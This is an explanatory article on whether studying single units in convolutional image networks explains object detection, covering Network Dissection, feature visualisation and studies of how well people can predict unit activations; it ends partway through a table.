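# Whether analysing individual neurons in convolutional networks explains how they detect objects

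## Convolutional networks, units and the two meanings of object detection

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers and returns a judgement about the image, usually a label such as "dog" or "kitchen". These networks became the standard tool for image recognition after 2012, when one won the field's main public contest by a wide margin. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside them, so a network can recognise a dog without anyone knowing how. One way to find out, borrowed from neuroscience, is to show the network many images and record which ones make a single component respond. Researchers who tried this reported components that respond to lamps, aeroplanes, dog heads or cars. Whether such findings explain how the network detects objects depends on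 what the components are, what "detect" means and what counts as an explanation.

### From pixels to a label

The component in question is the unit, also called a neuron. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a review of the field, define its output as a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is a constant called the bias, and the result h is the unit's activation. Most of the networks discussed below use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for F. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: F(z) = max(0, z).

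In a convolutional layer the weights form a small grid, the filter, and the program applies the same filter at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, the unit's feature map, with high numbers where the image matches the filter. A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a grey-scale image six pixels wide and six high, black (0) in its three left columns and white (1) in its three right columns. Take a 3×3 filter in which every row reads −1, 0, +1, with a bias of −1. As the filter moves from left to right it gives these values:

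| Image columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Weighted sum over three rows | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–5 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

"Edge detector" is a natural but loose name for this unit, which is active only around the boundary between black and white. If white is on the left and black on the right, the weighted sum at the boundary is −3 and the activation is zero. A faint edge, from 0 to 0.3, gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which ReLU also turns into zero. A thin white line on a black background activates the unit exactly as much as the original edge does.

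Pooling layers then shrink the feature map. Max pooling divides the map into small blocks and keeps the largest number in each. In the example, the left-hand 2×2 block contains 0, 2, 0, 2, so it becomes 2. It would still become 2 if the edge lay one pixel further left. Pooling discards some information about exact position and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts.

Filters in the next layer take these feature maps as input, so they respond to patterns of activations and only indirectly to pixels. The part of the image that can influence a unit at one position is its receptive field, and it grows with depth. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, point out that two stacked layers of 3×3 filters cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7. In practice, a unit draws on a smaller area than its theoretical receptive field. Zhou,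 Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small patches of an image one after another and recorded how much each unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of their network, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels square, while the measured one averaged 72 pixels square, about a seventh of the area.

Fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers. Each of their units has a weight for every unit in the previous layer, and the units no longer form a map of positions. The last layer has one unit per category. A function called softmax turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Engineers assign each output unit a category in advance, such as "tiger shark" or "lampshade", but they don't assign meanings to the units in hidden layers,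 which lie between the input and the output.

Training compares the output with the correct label, computes an error E, and changes every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the error, by the rule w ← w − α·∂E/∂w, where α sets the size of the step. Because E measures only the final answer, it does not require a hidden unit to correspond to anything people have a word for. This is why reports of units for lamps or dog heads attracted so much interest.

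### The networks and the photographs

Three networks recur throughout this literature. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with the correct label missing from its five best guesses in 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's designs, has 16 layers with weights and uses 3×3 filters throughout. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), describes GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which has 22 such layers but only a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. It is built from modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side.

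These designs are old, and far deeper networks surpassed them within a few years. Researchers still use them to study single units, partly because many earlier studies used them too, which makes results comparable.

The number of neurons in a convolutional network depends on whether each filter is counted once or again at every position. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted every position and reported 650,000 neurons for AlexNet. Researchers who study what units respond to usually count each filter once. By that count, AlexNet has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers and another 9,192 in its fully connected layers, including the output layer.

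The photographs come mainly from two collections, ImageNet and Places. ImageNet sorts its pictures under nouns from a large electronic dictionary. The contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories with one label per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Places has some 10 million photographs labelled by scene, such as bedroom, canyon or operating room (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*). ImageNet's labels include objects such as "dog" and "lampshade", but those in Places name only scenes, so if a unit in a network trained on Places responds to lamps, it developed that response without any labels for lamps.

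### Two meanings of object detection

In engineering, object detection is a task with set rules, which Russakovsky and colleagues distinguish from two easier tasks. In image classification, a program lists the categories present in an image. In single-object localisation, it also draws a box around one instance of each category. In object detection, it must box every instance of every target category, and it is penalised both for missing objects and for drawing boxes where there are none. *OverFeat* (2013), which handled all three tasks in a single framework, ranks detection as the hardest. An image may contain any number of objects, including none, so a detection system must also learn what background looks like. For an image of a street with three cars and a dog, a classifier can correctly answer "car", but a detection system must draw four boxes. Early systems detected objects by cutting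 out candidate regions and classifying each one separately.

The other meaning is much looser, and most studies of single units use it. When Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2014 that object detectors "emerge", they meant units inside a classifier. They had trained AlexNet's architecture on Places, without training it to identify objects or draw boxes around them. They then asked paid workers what the images that most strongly activated each unit had in common. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, they counted 115 that did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that, by their account, did.

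The two meanings are connected because a convolutional unit has a feature map, so a high activation indicates where something is in the image as well as that it is present. Zhou and colleagues used this to draw boxes around the regions where their labelled units were most active, and concluded that one network could recognise a scene and localise objects in a single pass. This is a fair point about where the information is, but people added labels such as "lamp" to the units afterwards, and drawing a few well-placed boxes falls far short of reliably finding every lamp in an image.

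Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to the name "object detector" even in its loose sense. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as one is "a terminological point". A strict definition might require the unit to separate its category from everything else without error, while a more lenient one might require only some activation threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. They think the units in question fail even a reasonable version of the test. Since the name is disputed, "object-selective unit" is the safer term for a unit that responds more to one kind of object than to others.

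The strict standard has an older history in neuroscience. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the phrase "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. For years people used the idea mostly as a joke, or as a contrast to the rival view that the brain represents a person by a pattern across many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things (a distributed code). Gale and colleagues make the idea exact by requiring every image of the category to activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside it. One of them, Jeffrey Bowers, had earlier reported such units for letters and words in small networks that modelled short-term memory.

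Zhou and colleagues never claimed this. They reported six units for lamps, each responding to a particular type of lamp. Such a unit will miss most lamps, but it is no less of a discovery for that. The dispute over "object detectors" is therefore partly about which of these standards the phrase implies and partly about evidence.

### What would count as an explanation

Suppose a network that classifies rooms contains a unit that responds to lamps. Saying that this unit "reveals how the network works" could be a claim about information, use or computation, and each claim needs different evidence.

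A unit carries information about lamps if someone who knew only its activation could guess better than chance whether a photograph contains a lamp. Researchers can establish this just by showing the network many images and comparing the unit's activations for those with and without lamps. The result is a correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of lamps, and it doesn't show anything about the rest of the network.

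The network may not use the information a unit carries. Later layers might multiply the unit's activation by weights close to zero, or a dozen other units might supply the same information. Testing this requires an intervention, most directly ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing what the network loses. Zhou and colleagues intervened on the image instead. They removed labelled objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the remaining objects in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. This is good evidence that the label "bedroom" depends on the bed, but it does not tie that dependence to any particular unit.

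Researchers have already disagreed about whether networks use the information that individual units carry. Zhou's group held that the detectors they found play an important part in identifying objects. According to Gale and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance, and warned that methods built around such units may be misleading. The two groups also measured selectivity differently, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

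An account of the computation would explain, step by step, how the response to lamps arises from the pixels and how the label arises from that response and others. For the edge filter above, nine weights, a bias and the ReLU are a complete account. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 1,728 weights, each attached to a unit that also needs explaining, and so on back through the four earlier layers. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles that attempted such an account for InceptionV1, a network with around 10,000 distinct neurons by the series' count. The plan was to study every neuron's connections as well as its responses. A set of features together with the weights that connect them is called a circuit, and finding circuits could help explain the steps of the computation. The series described its contents as early-stage exploratory research.

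### How far a finding reaches

Every study of units also generalises from what it examined, most commonly from the images that activate a unit most to all images. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 photographs, so a unit's top sixty are only about one in 12,000 of them. Even if those sixty show only lamps, how the unit responds to the rest, including all the other lamps, is unknown until someone checks.

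A catalogue of interpretable units may also reveal little about the network as a whole. The 115 units that Zhou and colleagues set aside feed the next layer just as the other 141 do, and the paper acknowledges that the 115 might represent textures or parts of objects that work alongside the object units. A deeper concern is that a network may spread a feature over many units (researchers call one form of this superposition). In that case, even a complete list of single units would not contain the feature.

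Finally, findings about AlexNet may not hold for other networks. One of the founding claims of the Distill series is universality, the idea that the same features and circuits recur across networks. If that is wrong, each new model has to be studied from scratch. An early comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that features in early layers, such as edge filters, are more likely to recur than those in late layers, such as lamp units. They ran about 200,000 images, half of objects and half of scenes, through two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, and took the 100 images that most activated each layer. In an early layer, 55 of the 100 came from ImageNet for the ImageNet-trained network and 47 for the Places-trained one. In the last hidden layer, the figures were 78 and 24.

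## The images that excite a unit most

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. Researchers either search a collection of photographs for these images or generate them with a program. Reports of units for lamps, dog heads or cars usually began with one of these methods. Since 2020, researchers based mainly in Tübingen have also tested how well people can predict a unit's behaviour after seeing such images, and the results are less encouraging than the images suggest.

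### Searching a collection of photographs

A program runs every photograph in the collection through a trained network and reduces the unit's feature map to one number, such as its highest or its average value. It then sorts the photographs by that number and keeps the top few. A researcher looks at these and tries to say what they have in common.

A unit's top photographs can be hard to interpret because each contains many things. If they all show a lamp beside a bed, the unit might be responding to the lamp, the pillow or the edge of the headboard. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed this with a "deconvnet", which runs the network's operations in reverse. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and passed the result back towards the pixels. Max pooling discards positions, so their program recorded where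 each block's maximum had been and used those positions to put values back. The output is a picture of the pattern that produced the activation.

The recorded positions come from one photograph, so the picture shows how the unit responds to that photograph, not how it behaves in general. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tried the method on a different design of network and reported no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Hadji and Wildes object to visualisation methods more broadly, because the interpretation is subjective and the people who judge the pictures are typically the ones who devised the method.

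Zhou and colleagues dealt with both problems in their study of the ImageNet and Places networks. To locate the region responsible for an activation, they used the patch-covering method mentioned earlier. They made about 5,000 copies of each of the images that most activated a unit, hiding a different 11×11-pixel patch in each copy. If hiding a patch changed the activation a lot, the unit depended on what lay underneath. They mapped these changes, centred the maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them to estimate the unit's receptive field. They could then use this estimate and the unit's feature map to crop each photograph to the region that activated the unit.

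They then left the interpretation to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 cut-outs with the strongest activations and did three things:

- named what they had in common, in the worker's own words;
- marked the images that did not fit;
- assigned the concept to one of six types, from simple elements and colours, through materials, surfaces and object parts, to whole objects and scenes.

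Zhou and colleagues mixed in three decoys, images that the unit responded to very weakly, and workers could not submit their answers unless they had marked the decoys. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the label. When Zhou and colleagues plotted which types of concept each layer held, they included only units with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

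In both networks, early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Zhou, gives a few examples from the last convolutional stage of the Places network. Workers labelled one unit "legs" (96% precision), another "ocean" (93%) and another "lamps" (84%). A "pool table" unit reached only 70% and would fail the paper's rule.

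The labelling procedure improves on a researcher's own impression. But the 84% for the lamp unit means only that about 50 of the 60 images that excited it most showed lamps. The procedure did not check the rest of the collection.

### Why the object units were a surprise

Zhou's slides report that 151 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the Places network are object detectors, compared with 59 of 256 in the ImageNet network. The paper implies a figure of 141 for Places. Neither document explains the difference, but the Places network has more object detectors by either count.

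Only the ImageNet network had object names among its labels. The Places network could have told scenes apart by their textures, their overall layout or fragments of objects. Zhou and colleagues chose scenes for this reason. If units for whole objects appeared anyway, there would be little doubt about which kind of representation the network had learned.

To explain why some kinds of object had more units than others, the researchers used 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined and named every object. The number of units for each kind of object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was and 0.84 with how useful it was for telling scenes apart, measured as the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. So the network seems to have developed units for the objects that helped it most with its task.

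Most photographs labelled "bedroom" contain a bed, so scene labels carry a good deal of indirect information about objects, which makes the finding less mysterious. Objects make up scenes roughly as parts make up objects, and the ImageNet network did have more units for object parts than the Places network. The workers recorded parts as a separate type, so a lower count of object units does not mean that the ImageNet network learned less about objects. Its object units also reflected the categories it was trained on. ImageNet has many animal categories, and 15 of the network's 256 units responded to dogs, with several more for dogs' bodies and legs.

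### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, does without photographs. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little so that the chosen unit's activation rises. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and many others have refined it. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the program looks for the image that maximises

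a(x) − λR(x)

by repeating the step

x ← x + η · ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x

Here η is the step size. R is the regulariser, a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The 3×3 edge filter described earlier, with −1, 0, +1 in every row, shows why a penalty is useful. Suppose the program starts from a patch of random greys and works with the unit's value before ReLU, because ReLU has a slope of zero wherever the unit is inactive. Each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the left column ends up black and the right one white. The middle column keeps its random greys because its weights are zero. A small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would turn that column a smooth mid-grey, and the result would look like a soft edge. It would be easier to recognise, but the softness would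 come entirely from the penalty, since the middle column has no effect on the unit's value.

In a deep network, unconstrained gradient ascent tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. Programs therefore shift and rotate the image slightly during the ascent, or add a term that favours the structure of natural photographs (an image prior). The method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, which most later tests use, can also produce several different images for one unit, since a unit may respond to more than one thing. The Distill articles on curve detectors draw part of their evidence from such images.

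*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports Olah and colleagues' argument that a synthetic image isolates the features that cause a unit to respond, whereas photographs may contain misleading correlations. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so a unit for eyes and a unit for whole faces could have the same top photographs. Gradient ascent can distinguish the two units, because if an eye alone is enough to excite the unit, nothing pushes the pixels towards the rest of the face.

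This is a good argument about where the image's contents come from. Anything that didn't come from the starting noise or the regulariser is there because it raised the activation. But a viewer sees only the finished image and has to work out which parts came from which source. Experiments would have to test whether people can do that.

### Testing the pictures on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test with right and wrong answers. Participants saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These images were synthetic in some trials and natural photographs in others. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activated it strongly,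 so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster on average. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that photographs helped more than synthetic images.

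A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking. People shown a single strongly activating image instead of the full set scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, units that others had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which counts against critics' suspicion that published visualisations look convincing because authors pick the best ones.

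One could object that the comparison favours photographs, since participants had to make their predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units behave on natural images, and that its supporters consider its independence from natural images an advantage. The reply is fair if the aim is to understand how a network recognises things in photographs.

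The scores are also close to the highest that could be expected, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes. A correct choice doesn't prove that the participant understood the unit. The researchers admit they were often surprised when people picked the right image. Some participants found the synthetic images tiring to interpret, which fits what Gale and colleagues found when they asked people to interpret such images.

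The first test did not address the causal argument directly, and comments from reviewers and audiences prompted a second one. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, one with a 90×90-pixel square covered where this reduced the activation most, and one where it reduced the activation least. Participants chose which version still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and the main analysis included 50 in each of five conditions.

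People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or a mixture of the two did about as well. The two lead authors took the test and scored only a few points higher, so a lack of effort or expertise does not explain the result. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time.

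*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, proposes measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises the probability that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly. This puts the two tests' results on one scale. In the first test, synthetic images raised the probability by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40. In the covering test, both raised it by about seven points.

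The reason for preferring synthetic images was that they would give people a better understanding of causes, and on this evidence they don't. The causal argument itself is not refuted, because a synthetic image might contain causal information that people fail to extract. A square patch is also crude and may hide several features at once, and people did better when the two covered versions differed more in how strongly they activated the unit.

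### Whether larger and newer networks are easier to read

There were reasons to hope that the successors to InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to pack several features into one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

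The task was the one Borowski and colleagues had used. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each unit. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine networks. None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool it) than for the ordinary version of the same design, but still much less than photographs.

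The 80% score held only for query photographs at the extremes of a unit's activations. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but made the choice harder by taking the query photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Although an image at that level still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do, performance fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers tested only reference photographs. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

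The harder test would be unfair if a unit's strongest images formed a separate group, with different content from those just below. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, about 12,000 images lie above the 99th percentile. A name based on the top nine, or even the top sixty, is therefore a guess about most of the images that activate the unit strongly, and although it may be a good guess for some units, the top images alone don't show which ones.

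### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe a mathematical counterpart to the drop below the extremes in *Don't trust your eyes*. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so the user knows the unit's lowest and highest values, f_min and f_max, and exactly which images produce them. They then examine how well the user can predict f(x) for a new image x.

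Always guessing the midpoint between f_max and f_min is off by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The paper proves that, for neural networks, including those trained in the usual way, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two images for which the prediction is off by at least that much. The user cannot be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

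Two invented units that respond to the brightness x of a single pixel show how units with identical visualisations can behave differently. Both give 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, and the output of each increases with x, so both have a white pixel as their visualisation. Unit A's output rises slowly to 0.05 at x = 0.9 and then steeply, while unit B's rises steeply to 0.95 at x = 0.1 and then slowly. For a mid-grey pixel, A gives about 0.03 and B about 0.97.

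Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight-line function of a single input. A user who knows that f changes slowly enough from one image to the next can tell whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but that knowledge has to come from another source.

These results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it. People scored well above chance in the easier tests, which shows that the images often do carry useful information. But the theorem rules out relying on that without checking. The same caution applies to photographs, because the sixty that excite a unit most also come from one end of its range of activation.

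Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked an ordinary, unmodified InceptionV1. They used the output units, whose meaning is known, and asked whether a synthetic image for "cat" activates the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. At each layer they calculated the average rank correlation between the activations for two images. They then placed the result on a scale:

score = (S_synthetic − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

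S_synthetic is the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same category, S_same is the similarity between photographs within a category, and S_different is the similarity between photographs from different categories. For the category "cat", a score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic image as it would another photograph of a cat, and 0 means the image is no closer to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza is.

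The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image need not have a photograph's colours and fine texture, but the mismatch continued into layers that researchers describe as responding to object parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

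That conclusion is compatible with the 82% in the first experiment with people. A synthetic image that activates a unit through a different route than photographs do can still show something of what the unit prefers, but it is a poor explanation of the computation behind the response. The check covered only output units, so it is unclear how far it applies to a lamp unit in a hidden layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They still consider the method useful for exploring a network, but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis and recommend combining it with other evidence, including photographs.

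More recent work seeks a middle course between the two methods. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), a separate group in China, argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that both methods have flaws. Synthetic images can activate a unit strongly but look like nothing in the natural world. Photographs that activate it above a cut-off look natural, but many may lie only just above the cut-off, so a small change in it can replace much of the sample and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

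Their alternative is to sample images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is its activation and β is a number the researcher chooses. With β = 0 the formula gives ordinary images, and as β grows it favours those with higher activations without imposing a sharp boundary. For a given average activation, the paper proves that this distribution stays at least as close to natural images as the one a cut-off produces, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

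In an artificial two-dimensional example, with both methods set to the same average activation, the distance from the original distribution was 0.51 for the new method and 0.62 for the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method's samples also changed less when the target shifted slightly. To produce pictures, the researchers steer a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards higher activations.

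They report that the approach works on DINOv3, a recent vision model, but there they visualise features that a second network has learned to extract from a layer's activations. They chose these features over single units because one unit may respond to several concepts at once, in which case no single name would fit even a perfectly representative set of images.

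## Matching units to labelled objects

Workers who label a unit a lamp detector after viewing the sixty images that activate it most never see the lamps that fail to activate it. Naming units by hand is also slow, and newer networks have thousands of them. Network Dissection, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2017, instead uses images in which every object is already outlined and labelled. A program measures how well the regions where a unit is active match the regions where each kind of object appears, and names the unit after the closest match. The measurement covers every image in the collection, so objects that the unit misses lower its score.

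### How the algorithm works

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, label a unit in five steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and collect the unit's feature map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 1% of positions, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image, interpolating between grid points, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
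4. For every concept on a list, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that belong to the concept.
5. Label the unit with the concept that matches best, and discard the label if the score is below 4%.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where either or both are true)

The program adds up pixels over the whole collection before dividing. The denominator grows when the unit is inactive on an aeroplane, and also when it is active on a photograph without aeroplanes.

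An earlier version of the method, described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), used a different threshold, the top 0.5% of activations, and took its outlines from Broden, which merges five labelled datasets and covers 1,197 concepts. A pixel in Broden can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The 2020 version gets its outlines from a segmentation network, which is trained separately to mark 1,825 concepts in any photograph. The method therefore no longer needs hand-labelled images, but it scores units against another network's predictions, which may be wrong.

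The 4% cut-off is a convention. Zhou and colleagues report that moving it changes how many units count as detectors, but not how networks rank by number of detectors. They also asked paid raters whether labels described most of a unit's top image patches. Some labels came from the program and others from people, and the raters were not told which. The program's labels did best in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and worst for textures and early layers. For one unit, people had written "windows" where the program chose "chequered". Like the workers in the 2014 study, these raters saw only top patches.

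### What the units of VGG-16 matched

Bau's group applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 scene categories. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count distinct concepts, 93 in all, and more than one unit can match the same concept, as happened with "airplane".

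The last of the network's 13 convolutional layers matched the most object classes. The layer that matched the most parts was conv5_1, two layers earlier, whose units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. This is roughly what one would expect if the network assembled objects from parts. However, the number of object classes rises much more between the two layers than the number of parts falls, and the reference program defined "part" broadly. For each of the 335 object classes it could recognise, it also counted the top, bottom, left and right halves as parts, so a unit for the upper half of a building would count as a part detector. These halves make up 1,340 of the program's 1,452 parts.

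The best-known unit in the study is number 150, which matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. As with the lamp units in the 2014 study, no training label named the object. Five of the 365 categories relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs in these categories don't always contain an aeroplane.

### What an overlap of 9% means

An IoU of 9% sounds low, and what it implies depends on how much of the images aeroplanes cover. Suppose they cover 0.5% of all pixels. The unit is active on 1% by construction. If the overlap is i, then

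i / (1% + 0.5% − i) = 0.09, so i ≈ 0.124%

About 12% of the unit's active area therefore lies on aeroplanes, and the unit covers about 25% of all aeroplane pixels. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| IoU | Share of the active area on aeroplanes | Share of aeroplane pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (chance) | 0.5% | 1% |
| 4% (the cut-off) | 6% | 12% |
| 9% (unit 150) | 12% | 25% |
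| 50% (the highest possible) | 50% | 100% |

On these assumptions, aeroplanes are about 25 times as common in the unit's active area as in the images overall, which is strong evidence that the unit carries information about aeroplanes. But about 88% of its active area is on something else, and for a unit that only just meets the cut-off, that share is about 94%. A label that just passes may therefore describe very little of what the unit does, even if it is the best label available.

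Some of the shortfall comes from the method. The feature maps in conv5_3 have 14 × 14 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels across. At that resolution, 1% of positions is about two cells per image, which is too coarse to trace a wing. The fixed threshold also limits the score for concepts much rarer or much more common than the unit's activity. If sky filled 30% of all pixels, a unit that was active only on sky could score at most 1/30, or 3.3%, and would lose its label.

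The segmentation network used as the reference also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that followed every aeroplane perfectly would score too low wherever the network drew the outline wrongly, and a unit that made the same mistakes as the network would score too high. The 23.4% is an average over many object classes, so the network may do better or worse on aeroplanes.

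Unit 150 does much better at the easier task of detecting whether a photograph contains an aeroplane at all, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Neither figure shows whether the network relies on the unit, so Bau's group also removed units and measured how much worse the network became at recognising categories such as "ski resort".

### Formulas instead of single names

If most of a unit's active area lies outside its label, the label may be too short. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced single concepts with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a later design than VGG-16, also trained on scenes. Their program starts with the concepts that score best alone, extends each with every other concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU,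 and repeats. This method, called beam search, avoids testing every possible formula.

A label that combines several concepts can describe a unit more accurately than a single concept. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Using three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and using ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept label includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields. "Bullring" was misleading because the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

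Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Part of this rise is automatic, because a search over formulas of up to ten concepts includes the one-concept formulas, so its best score can't be lower.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of these units had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had a visual theme that was not obvious from the words. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, a concept missing from the list. The remaining ten were narrower versions of a listed concept.

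The better a formula fitted a unit, the more often the network tended to be right about images that activated the unit (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas find this unsurprising, because people had chosen the listed concepts as relevant to scenes. The correlation doesn't show that the units cause the correct answers.

### Activations below the peak

Formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. They also measured how much of the active area each label covered, which the calculation for unit 150 could only estimate. For ResNet-18 the averages were:

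| Label | Activations described | IoU | Share of the active area inside the label | Share of the label's area that is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | Top 0.5% | 0.05 | 14% | 15% |
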